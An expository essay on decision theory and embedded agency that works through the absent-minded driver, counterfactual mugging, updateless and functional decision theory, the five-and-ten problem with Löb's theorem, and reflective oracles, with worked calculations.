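### The absent-minded driver

So far, the agents have remembered what they have already done. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver on a motorway with two exits that look the same. When he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1.

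With a working memory, he would pass the first exit, leave at the second and get 4. Without one, he has to follow the same rule at both exits. Always leaving gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he can expect

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The driver should therefore continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3, as calculated in Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*.

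We showed earlier that choosing at random can't beat the best action in an ordinary problem. In that proof, the agent can choose separately in each state, but the driver has to use the same probability at both exits. Choosing at random gives him a 2/9 chance of passing the first exit and leaving at the second, which he can't do by always exiting or always continuing.

Suppose he compares only the two fixed rules and plans to always continue. He will pass both exits, so when he reaches one, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. So he wants to leave, although his tastes haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the paradox of the absentminded driver.

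They add that his reasoning can be circular. If he always leaves when he reaches an exit, he would have left at the first one, so this must be the first. But leaving at the first exit is worth 0, so he should continue.

Unlike Ines, the driver still weighs the outcomes as he did when planning, but he now has to assign a probability to being at each exit. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives.

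In their example, a car leaves at each exit it reaches with probability 1/2. At the start, the chance that it will leave at the second exit is 1/4. A passenger who finds himself at an exit but can't tell which gives the first a probability of 2/3, because the car always reaches the first exit but reaches the second only half the time. His probability that the car leaves at the second exit is now 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, although he knew all along that he would be at an exit.

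### Is the driver inconsistent?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the driver does face different considerations when planning than at an exit, but that there is no paradox. When he plans, he chooses for both exits at once, whereas at an exit he controls only what he does there and has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given.

We can check this for the plan of continuing with probability 2/3. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so when he is at an exit, he assigns a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first.

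- Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing from the first exit takes him to the second, where his plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing from the second is worth 1. Continuing now is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. If he instead imagined resetting the probability for the rest of the journey, he would prefer to continue with probability 1/3. But that calculation uses 3/5, which comes from the old plan, while assuming that he follows a new plan at both exits.

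If the driver plans to continue with probability p, the advantage of continuing over leaving at an exit is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). This is the slope of the payoff curve divided by the expected number of exits he reaches. So if he could gain by acting differently at an exit, he could also have gained by choosing a different plan. The driver who always continues wants to leave because p = 1 is not the best plan.

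*Remarks on the absentminded driver* also finds no serious inconsistency. The driver values his plan at 4/3 at the start and 1.6 at an exit, even though he expected to reach one, but this change gives him no reason to break the plan.

This reply works only if the driver can choose at random. If he can't, always continuing is his best policy, yet at an exit he calculates that leaving is worth 2. If he acts on that calculation, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. A device that kept him on the motorway would therefore be worth 1 to him, even though his utilities never change, the journey is finite and nobody predicts his choices.

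Even a driver who can randomise can have no reason to change a bad plan. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and passing both is worth 2. A driver who always leaves knows that any exit he reaches is the first. If he continued, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. Always continuing would give him 2, but he can't switch to that policy by changing what he does at only one exit, so he needs to have chosen it before setting off.

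### What a written record is worth

The driver's problem conflicts with the premise that the state is enough to choose an action. The world state includes which exit he is at, but his action can't depend on that because nothing in his brain records it. If he marks the dashboard when he passes an exit, he can get 4, which is 4 − 4/3 = 8/3 more than he can expect without the mark, or 3 more if he can't choose at random. Marking the dashboard is state augmentation, which works only if the agent can read the record when it chooses.

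When an agent can't observe the state directly, engineers often use its beliefs about the state instead. That doesn't restore the ordinary Bellman equation here, because the driver's probability of being at the first exit is 1/(1 + p), which depends on his own policy. Hugo's problem depends on his policy in much the same way, but the driver's dependence comes from his own forgetting rather than from someone else's prediction.

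## Does choosing a whole policy at once repair the formalism?

Hugo's best policy is to pay the driver, but once he is in town his best action is to keep the money. Several philosophers and computer scientists would settle such conflicts in favour of the policy. They propose that the agent find the whole policy with the highest expected total utility and follow it, even when a later step looks worse than an alternative once the agent reaches it. This proposal leaves the utilities u(s,t) unchanged.

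### Two objectives

Starting in state s₀, a policy chooser takes

π* = the policy π that maximises E[u(s₀,0) + u(s₁,1) + … + u(s_N,N) | π].

The Bellman equation instead gives, for each state s and date t,

π_t(s) = the action a that maximises Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s').

The policy chooser compares whole policies once, from the start. The Bellman agent compares actions afresh at every date, from wherever it then is.

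To see when they agree, take any situation h that the agent might reach on some date. Let P be the probability that it gets there under policy π, G its expected total if it does, and H its expected total if it doesn't. The policy is then worth

P × G + (1 − P) × H.

In an ordinary problem, changing only what π prescribes in h changes G but not P or H, because nothing that happens before h, or instead of it, depends on what the agent would do there. The action with the highest G therefore also gives the highest total, so an agent in h can ignore P and H. Apart from ties, the two methods agree in every situation that the best policy might lead to. In situations it never leads to, the policy chooser can prescribe anything, while the Bellman equation still selects the best action.

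When others respond to the policy, P and H can change too. By planning to pay, Hugo lowers G from 1,000 to 999 but raises P from 0.1 to 0.9. We no longer need a separate act of committing, or an extra bit in the state to record it, because the driver already responds to the instruction "pay in town".

Choosing a whole policy also changes the result for Ines's tax return, although nobody predicts her. If she evaluates policies with the date 0 weights, she picks the policy of doing the return, which is worth 2, and carries it out on date 1 as if she had bought the lock. But she would pick the opposite policy with the date 1 weights, so the proposal is incomplete until we say which date's weights to use.

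Choosing a whole policy at once also gives up the main convenience of backward induction. If later instructions can affect earlier events, we can't in general solve the problem one date at a time, as we did for Omar.

### Paying for a coin that has already landed

The policy changes P in Hugo's case, but in the counterfactual mugging it changes H. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns about this setup after the coin has landed tails.

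Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0. Once the agent has seen tails, paying is worth −100. The agent's policy doesn't affect the probability of tails, which is ½, but a policy of paying lowers G from 0 to −100 and raises H from 0 to 10,000.

The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is right with probability q, paying has an expected value of 5,000q − 50 in advance and refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − q), so paying is the better policy whenever q is above 0.505.

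Unlike Hugo, who has been rescued by the time he pays, an agent that pays here has received nothing and knows it never will. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends paying, and the same is true for Hugo once he is in town.

The payment looks less odd when compared with a bet on credit. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet on a fair coin that pays two dollars for a win and costs one dollar for a loss. He takes no deposit, and he pays winners only if he predicts that they would have paid after losing. Someone who would never pay after losing can't win anything either, while someone who would pay gains an average of 50 cents a toss. Once someone has lost, they gain nothing by handing over the dollar, as in the mugging. The main difference is that the agent in the mugging never agreed to bet.

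### From resolutions to computations

Versions of policy choice differ in what the agent chooses and in what knowledge it uses to choose. Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013) traces one line of them to the philosopher David Gauthier. In the 1980s, Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out the later steps of a plan if following the plan maximised expected utility at some earlier time, which he didn't specify.

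In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, it is the time at which the agent actually made a resolution. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives an example from McClennen in which two players, Row and Column, move in turn. With labels added, the payoffs are as follows, Row's first:

| | Column honours | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row guards | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

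Row moves first. Column does better by exploiting, whatever Row has done, so Row expects that and guards, and each gets 2. If Column resolves to honour Row's trust, and Row can tell, then Row trusts, and Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. Column could then get 4 by exploiting, but a resolute Column acts on its resolution and gets 3.

As Greene points out, this doesn't help an agent that had no warning. In the mugging, the agent first hears of the coin after it has landed, so the agent has no earlier resolution to keep.

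Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory does not require the agent to commit in advance. It starts from a causal diagram, a network of arrows from causes to effects, and adds points for the outputs of abstract computations. If a predictor runs the same computation as the agent, a single point has arrows to both the prediction and the action. The agent compares what would follow from each possible output of that computation, and so takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But it makes this comparison using everything it knows when it chooses, so in counterfactual mugging, it no longer counts the heads branch after seeing tails and refuses to pay.

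Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) removes that last step. The agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is another program that runs S, and the agent has preferences about how the world program runs. On receiving X, the agent chooses the Y that gives the best result across all the ways the world might run, including those that X has ruled out. On the input "tails", it still counts the run in which the coin lands heads, so it pays. This approach became known as updateless decision theory.

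In ordinary problems, an agent that never revises its probabilities behaves like one that does. Wei Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent states the probability that each ball will be red as the balls are drawn one by one, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. Its answer to the input "the first ball was red" affects its score only in the runs that begin with a red ball. In four-ninths of those runs the second ball is also red, so the best answer is 4/9, the same answer an agent that updates normally would give. This is the case in which P and H don't depend on what the agent does in h.

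Under the 2009 theory, the agent chooses its output for one input at a time rather than choosing a whole policy. Suppose two copies of the agent receive the inputs 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they give different answers. The best answer to 1 depends on the answer to 2, so an agent that considers each input separately may give the same answer to both. In a 2010 revision, the agent chooses the complete table of inputs and outputs at once.

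Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later set out functional decision theory, in which the agent chooses the output of its decision function. They call the link between an agent and its predictor subjunctive dependence. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* explains it with a calculator. If you predict that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction and the calculator's output both depend on the addition function, though neither affects the other. People use the name "functional decision theory" both for versions that update on observations and for versions that don't.

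In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett keeps the causal theorists' idea of dependence but applies it to policies. Barnett argues that causal decision theory goes wrong by ignoring predictors and simulations, which respond to how an agent would act in a given situation. The resulting theory requires the agent to disregard observations it makes at certain times. Barnett thinks this is an advantage for an agent that has to give others reliable assurances.

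| Theory | What the agent chooses | The knowledge it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute choice | A plan, which it later carries out | What it knew when it resolved |
| Timeless | The output of a computation that others may also run | What it knows now |
| Updateless (2009) | Its output for the input it has received | What it knew before any input |
| Updateless (2010) | Its outputs for all possible inputs | What it knew before any input |
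| Functional | The output of its decision function | Differs between versions |
| Policy-based causal | A policy | What it knows, apart from certain observations |

### Is it rational to pay?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each action will yield, it should choose the action with the highest utility. Hugo in town and the agent that has seen tails both meet this condition, so the principle implies that neither should pay. Paying 100 for nothing is a loss by the agent's own utility, and we can see this without a theory of prediction.

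Causal decision theorists can agree that Hugo is better off being disposed to pay. They hold that a disposition may be worth having even though it leads to irrational acts. Greene quotes the moral that Allan Gibbard and William Harper draw from Newcomb's problem, that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Yudkowsky illustrates the causal theorists' case with a superintelligence that rewards people for believing the sky is green. The reward would be a reason to acquire the belief, if one could, but it wouldn't make the sky green. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* reprints a referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. It also treats as familiar the point that being irrational can sometimes be beneficial, and it rejects their account.

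Greene replies that the driver doesn't reward irrationality. Suppose Hugo would feel so guilty about cheating the driver that paying is his best option even by causal decision theory. The driver would rescue him, but would leave him behind if this same Hugo were likely to keep the money irrationally. The comparison with the green sky therefore fails, because that reward depends on holding a false belief, while the rescue depends on whether Hugo will pay, whatever his reasons.

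The same reply bears on Arntzenius and colleagues' defence of Eve, who they said lost out because she couldn't bind herself. Greene observes that Hugo would also be rescued if he were charming enough to talk any driver into taking him, but we wouldn't conclude that the driver punishes people for lacking charm. Either charm or the ability to bind himself would get Hugo a ride, but the driver leaves him behind because of what he will do in town.

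This removes one excuse, but it doesn't prove that paying is rational. A causal theorist can accept that the driver responds only to the act and still say that the act, when it comes, causes only a loss.

Another argument for choosing whole policies is that an agent that chooses act by act would stop doing so if it could. Yudkowsky argues that a causal or evidential agent that can modify itself will choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. As with the contract, a causal agent in Newcomb's problem would irrevocably resolve to take only the opaque box if it could do so before the prediction, because its resolution would cause the predictor to fill the box.

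The agent wouldn't make such a resolution just because an act is bad news. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, a gene makes people both chew gum and die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects them. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Most chewers have the gene, so chewing is a bad sign, yet resolving in advance not to chew would only raise a person's risk. Asking whether a commitment would have changed the earlier event gives us the test we lacked for the agent that wouldn't pet a kitten. A commitment would have changed the driver's prediction, but not anyone's genes or the presence of the parasite.

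The argument from self-modification is limited, however, because a causal agent rewrites itself only for the effects the rewriting will have. It has no reason to commit to one-boxing if the predictor examined it last year, or to paying in the mugging once the predictor has acted. An agent that rewrote itself for this reason would still fall short of one that always follows the policy that was best at the outset.

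### The bomb in the left-hand box

In Bomb, a case from MacAskill's critique, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left may contain a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor that is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in Left if and only if it predicted that the agent would take Right. The agent looks into Left and sees a bomb. The agent also knows that it will never meet another person or face another prediction.

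Suppose the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and that dying is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. An agent whose policy is to take Right almost certainly sees a bomb and loses $100. If its policy is to take Left, it almost certainly finds no bomb, and its expected loss is D × 10⁻²⁴ dollars. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶. Under functional decision theory, an agent that does see the bomb still takes Left and burns to death, although taking Right would have cost it only $100.

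MacAskill thinks no plausible theory can recommend this. Another critic, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, finds the theory's recommendations extremely implausible and also considers the theory too underspecified to make any real recommendations.

A defender can answer, correctly, that agents with this policy almost never see a bomb and that almost all of them save their $100. We defended Hugo's paying in the same way, so anyone who accepts that defence but rejects this one has to explain the difference. One possible difference is that Hugo has already benefited from his policy when he pays, while the agent in front of the bomb knows that its policy has failed. But the agent in the mugging has been unlucky too, so anyone who relies on this difference should also refuse to pay on tails. A policy chooser can't appeal to the size of the loss, because the calculation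 already includes it.

### A theory of commitment

Both sides agree that Hugo should bind himself to paying if he can do so before the driver looks, but they disagree about whether to call the payment itself rational.

One proposal is to treat the two sides as compatible. Decision theory would cover which act is best at the moment of choice, and a separate theory of commitment would cover what one should have committed to doing. A person could make one general commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been best to have committed to. Hugo could then pay while agreeing that paying is a loss at the time he does it. In Bomb, the person would take Left and regard it as the terrible result of a commitment that was worth making.

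This makes policy choice easier to accept, since nobody has to claim that burning to death is the best available act. It leaves the practical question of whether people can make such a commitment and keep it. But the reason for committing applies only to predictions made after the commitment. Supporters can reply that this hardly matters for people, since nobody has modelled them closely enough to predict whether they would commit. It could matter for a computer program if someone had a copy of its code from the start.

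### Which earlier standpoint?

Every version of policy choice except the timeless one judges the policy from some standpoint other than the agent's present one. Greene shows that the choice of standpoint matters by putting one Newcomb problem inside another. Someone will offer the agent $1,000. An early predictor gives it $1 billion on predicting that it will accept. A later predictor gives it $1 million on predicting that it will refuse. Each is right 90% of the time, which gives the plans these expected values:

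| Standpoint | Accept the $1,000 | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Before both predictions | $900,101,000 | $100,900,000 |
| Between them (the billion is already settled) | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| After both (the million is settled too) | $1,000 | $0 |

An agent that followed whatever plan was best at *some* earlier time would have to both accept and refuse. Greene instead evaluates plans from the beginning, before any prediction could have been made. He considers starting at the agent's birth but prefers the beginning of everything, because it seems arbitrary to care about a prediction made just after one's birth and ignore one made just before.

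That fixes a time, but the agent doesn't have to be limited to what it knew then. Greene lets the agent use what it has since learned about its problem, such as how reliable the driver is. If the agent in the mugging may also use the fact that the coin lands tails, the best plan is to refuse, even from the beginning. To get the answer policy choosers want, the agent has to know the rules of the mugging but not the result of the toss. Perhaps nobody was ever in that position, and it isn't obvious how to decide in general which facts the agent should set aside.

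Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which Greene discusses, uses the agent's initial probabilities instead of an initial time. Greene objects that if these are the probabilities the agent would have with no evidence at all, it wouldn't know whether the prediction had happened yet. Suppose the agent gave that an even chance, and a nearly perfect predictor had offered it $1 million for being willing to pay. Planning to pay would then seem to bring in only $500,000 on average, so under the theory the agent should refuse any higher price. Agents that refused would miss the million, which is the result that policy choice was supposed to prevent.

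### Observations that nobody planned for

A policy can specify an action for every observation the agent has thought of. If Ines foresees that her tax return may be much longer than usual, her policy can include dropping it in that case. She gains nothing by waiting to decide, because the policy already specifies whatever she would do on learning the facts.

Real agents meet things they never considered, which is an argument for deciding later. For any set of actions, the expected value of the best action after learning something is at least as high as the expected value of the best action now. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that an informed decision is therefore never worse in expectation than an uninformed one. Schwarz calls this conclusion clearly false, and the mugging shows one way it can fail. An act-by-act agent that must decide before the toss will choose to pay, and has an expected payoff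 of 4,950. If it waits to see the coin, it will refuse on tails, and the predictor, who foresees this, will give it nothing on heads.

A later version of updateless decision theory is meant to keep both advantages. The agent evaluates an action's direct results using its latest beliefs. It evaluates effects that run through someone's prediction using the beliefs of its most recent earlier self that could still have committed to the action and hadn't yet seen how things turned out. It then adds the two values. Suppose Hugo reaches town and learns that he could use the money he promised the driver to save someone's life, which he values at 5,000. His earlier self, who never imagined this, thought that being someone who pays was worth about 800. Hugo therefore breaks his word, but he would have kept it if breaking it had gained him less than about 800.

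This seems closer than an unbreakable rule to how sensible people treat promises. It works only if the earlier self can say roughly what the commitment was worth and the later self's estimates can be trusted. If Hugo predictably exaggerates every need he meets on the road, the driver will foresee that.

### Why would the later brain comply?

Settling the standpoint would show only which policy is best. What Hugo does in town would still depend on the state of his brain, through a = g(b). An engineer could write a program's g so that at each choice it works out the best policy and takes the prescribed action. Such a program would pay even with no warning and no memory of a resolution. But Hugo has to act with the brain he already has, and if it picks the best action available in town, he won't pay, even though another policy had a higher value in the desert.

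Greene describes an everyday case in which the predictor is the agent's own brain. A runner who can't face his usual four laps makes a deal with himself to run only three. But he knows that after three laps, a fourth will seem worth running. If he predicts that he will run it, the deal has no effect and he stays at home. Suppose three laps are worth 10 to him and the fourth adds 1. The policy of stopping after three is worth 10, and the policy of taking the best action at each step is worth 0. The environment depends on his policy even though no one else is involved.

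He could try stopping at three today so that he believes himself next time. Greene doubts this works if he knows why he is stopping, because he can always tell himself he will do whatever is best next time, regardless of what he has tried to make himself believe.

A person may be unable to carry out the policy that is best on paper. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which separates the intention from the act, a billionaire will pay someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, but they don't have to drink it to get the money. On paper, the best policy is to form the intention and drop it after midnight, but a person who knows that they will drop the intention may be unable to form it.

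## Can an agent compare actions it can predict it will not take?

In Kavka's puzzle, people who know how they will act tomorrow may be unable to form an intention tonight. Self-knowledge can also interfere with much simpler choices. To pick the best action, an agent has to work out what would follow from each one, including those it will reject. Omar could do this because his transition function had an entry for every action. But the state of an agent's brain fixes its action. A self-referential agent, whose model of the world includes a model of how it chooses, may therefore be able to predict which action it will take. It then has to evaluate the others while knowing that they won't happen.

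### How a program can prefer 5 to 10

Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe a reasonable-looking program that takes the $5. We can call it A, and call its world U. The world is also a program, and it pays out whatever A takes. A knows the full code of both. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

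if A takes 5, U pays x; and if A takes 10, U pays y,

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

If the search is long enough, A always takes the 5, even though the obvious sentence of this form has x = 5 and y = 10 and would lead A to take the 10. A's choice follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 about proof systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

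Löb's proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. We are assuming that P is true if it is provable, so P is true. We have shown that P is true if S is provable, and this is equivalent to S. So S is provable, and P follows.

Now let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, U pays 5; and if A takes 10, U pays 0".

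1. Suppose P is provable. Then A finds a proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the 5.
2. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because logicians count an "if … then" sentence as true whenever its "if" part is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.

A's proof system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. A therefore finds a proof and takes the 5.

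Everything A has proved is true, so thinking for longer won't reveal a mistake. But the statement "if A takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true only because A doesn't take the 10.

A's rule treats the two amounts differently, since A takes the 5 if it finds a suitable proof and the 10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that searches for proofs of this form, shortest first, and takes the amount with the higher utility in the first proof it finds. It takes the 10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But if we replace U with a complicated program that pays the same amounts, the straightforward proof gets much longer and the misleading one doesn't, so the program may find the misleading one first.

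People make strange predictions about untaken actions too. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because the $10 is better. But A makes its strange prediction about the better option, and rejects that option because of the prediction.

### Dividing by zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. To find the expected utility of an action a, it needs the probability of each outcome o given that action:

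P(o|a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, the numerator and denominator on the right are both zero for the 10, so the fraction is undefined. Standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that knows its own code should therefore be certain of what that code outputs.

The agent could assign its own value to the action it predicts it will not take. But it could then believe, without violating the laws of probability, that taking the 10 would pay nothing. It would never discover its mistake, because it never takes the 10.

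We could give every action a nonzero probability. The conditional values would then exist, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that they may be useless. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and would take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably do harmful things, so going right looks disastrous. If the agent goes left for this reason, its choice doesn't depend on what is on either path.

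The agent would do better to actually take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It could follow the rule that whenever it is too sure what it will do, it does something else. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will try the 10 and find that it yields 10.

This has its own drawbacks. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an online version of part of the same work, Garrabrant points out that such an agent will sometimes try things it can't undo, such as switching itself off. A random act may also have different results from the same act done as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, but won't hire someone disposed to steal. Similarly, if Hugo usually paid the driver but kept his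 money on a few random occasions, he would find that keeping it left him 1 better off.

One commenter suggested giving each alternative an infinitely small probability, so that the agent could condition on it but would never take it. Garrabrant replied with a case in which two identical programs each choose between 5 and 10, and get nothing if their choices differ. Let p be the probability that a program takes the 10. The program can prove that its twin will do the same, which makes its expected payoff 5 + 5p. But by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the twin takes the 5, which makes the payoff 5 − 5p. The second proof works if the programs take the 5 whenever their proofs conflict, because then both do take the 5. The commenter answered that the twin would also have a tiny chance of deviating, so neither program could prove what the other would do. Garrabrant also objected more generally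 that the remedy relies on a boundary between the agent and the world, which an embedded agent lacks.

Even if every action has a positive probability, an agent may expect to choose badly. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves this with n boxes and a predictor that knows how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each one. The predictor puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n. The agent can work out which box that is, but thinks it will choose a different one with probability at least 1 − 1/n. Suppose there are two boxes, and the agent thinks it will take the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. The prize is then in the second box, which the agent expects not to take. If it thought it was more likely to take the second box than the first, the prize would be in the first. Hoang notes that AIXI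 avoids this result only because its environments can't depend on its uncertainty about itself.

### Knowing that one maximises

An agent can misjudge its options even when it doesn't know which action it will take. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky quotes an example from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. An agent chooses among numbered actions, each worth the same as its number. It correctly values action 7 at 7, then considers action 6. Because it always maximises and knows it could get 7, it reasons that if it chose action 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7. The inference is valid, even though action 6 is worth only 6.

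Here self-knowledge makes the agent overvalue the worse option, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it made the agent undervalue the better one. Drescher concludes that an agent imagining an action has to specify which facts it holds fixed. It can't keep both the true value of action 6 and the fact that it always maximises.

Yudkowsky's solution is causal intervention, a method the computer scientist Judea Pearl helped to develop. The agent draws a network of causes and effects and sets its choice to *action 6*. It deletes whatever would normally determine that choice and recalculates only what the choice affects. The agent draws no conclusions about why it chose action 6, so action 6 is worth 6. In the five-and-ten problem, setting A's choice to 10 makes U equal 10.

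The drawback is that the agent calculates with assumptions it knows to be false. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. He thinks a causal agent that likes smoking is right to smoke, but the agent calculates as if smoking were not evidence of having the gene. In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of error leads it to take both boxes.

Timeless decision theory intervenes on the output of the agent's computation instead of on its physical act, so the prediction changes too. For this, the agent needs a network showing everywhere that its computation makes a difference. Yudkowsky admits that writing a program to find such networks would be very difficult.

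Drescher agreed that the timeless theory avoids the mistake about action 6, but saw it as one of several ways to decide what to hold fixed. He had suggested that the agent ask which facts it would do best to ignore, and repeat the question until the answer stops changing. Yudkowsky objected that the final answer depends on the theory the agent starts with. A causal agent could end up using timeless reasoning only for predictions not yet made, just as it would rewrite itself only to influence those predictions.

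### Not knowing until one decides

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Vladimir Nesov, 2010) presents a version of Newcomb's problem in which the world is a program without inputs, and uses neither random acts nor causal networks. The world program contains the agent's program and a predictor's program, which always gives the same output as the agent's but may look quite different. The code already determines the payoff, so the agent may seem to have nothing to control.

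Nesov replies that the agent doesn't know its output until it has computed it. It can make the sentence "the agent takes one box" true by taking one box. Before it decides, it looks for a proof of a sentence such as

if the agent takes one box, the world pays 1,000,000; and if it takes two boxes, the world pays 1,000.

Once the agent finds a proof, it takes one box. The conditional about two boxes is then true only because its condition is false, but the agent can't know this until it has decided, so the option it rejects looks like a consistent possibility. If the agent could prove both that taking two boxes pays 1,000 and that it pays 2,000, it would have proved that it doesn't take two boxes, which it normally can't do.

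In the five-and-ten problem, however, A can prove that it won't take the 10. From there it can prove any claim about what would happen if it took the 10. One safeguard, proposed in the comments on Nesov's post, is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action. As long as its proofs are reliable, the agent can then never prove that it won't take an action. Garrabrant says that with this rule the program will eventually prove that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10.

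The drawback is that the agent must remain unable to prove what it will do, even if an outsider can prove it easily. Garrabrant also warns that the rule may fail if the program finds proofs in an arbitrary order. The program might prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without separately proving "I take the 5". The combined statement wouldn't trigger the rule, but the program could still use it to complete the misleading proof. And in a complicated world, the agent may not find any useful proof in a reasonable time.

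### Oracles that answer at random

The chicken rule keeps an agent from knowing its own action. Reflective oracles instead give agents consistent beliefs about themselves and one another. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that an oracle can answer questions about programs that use that same oracle, such as whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above ½.

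A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either definite answer is wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that borderline case the oracle may give either answer.

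Such an oracle also helps when several agents try to predict one another. Each agent needs a list of policies the others might follow, including the ones they actually follow. If we add the first agent's best policy to the second agent's list, the second agent's beliefs change. Its best policy may then change too, in which case we have to revise the first agent's list, and this can go on forever. With a reflective oracle, a single list can include every agent that reasons with that list.

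No computer could implement such an oracle exactly. For some reflective oracles, a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but we can't tell when they have settled. An agent can also learn from the oracle only how likely it is to take the 10, which isn't enough to determine what would happen if it did.

### A model that covers the agent's own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues give the agent a single model of itself and everything else. They use the word "universe" for a probability distribution over whole histories of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it works with a weighted average of many, ρ. For any history h, this gives it two kinds of prediction:

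- ρ(a|h), the probability that it will take action a. This is its self-model.
- ρ(e|h,a), the probability of percept e if it takes action a. This is its environment model.

The agent revises its weights after each action as well as after each percept. Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own actions, but unlike this agent, it has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. It learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts.

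The difference matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a player who may be an exact copy of the agent. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The agent cares only about the current round. It thinks the other player is a copy with probability α, and otherwise has a policy drawn independently from the same pool. If a policy from the pool cooperates with probability c, then

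cooperating is worth 2α + 2(1 − α)c,

defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − α)c.

The agent should therefore cooperate if α is above ½. Self-AIXI doesn't treat its own move as evidence about the other player's, so for it, defecting is always better by 1.

Meulemans and colleagues also study a repeated version in which two identical agents don't know at first that they're identical. They make the same move in every round, which is evidence that they are copies. Suppose α starts at ¼, and a policy from the pool defects in the first round with probability ½ and in both of the first two rounds with probability ¼. After one round of mutual defection α is 0.4, and after two it is about 0.57, so both agents cooperate from the third round on. If α starts low enough, they defect forever.

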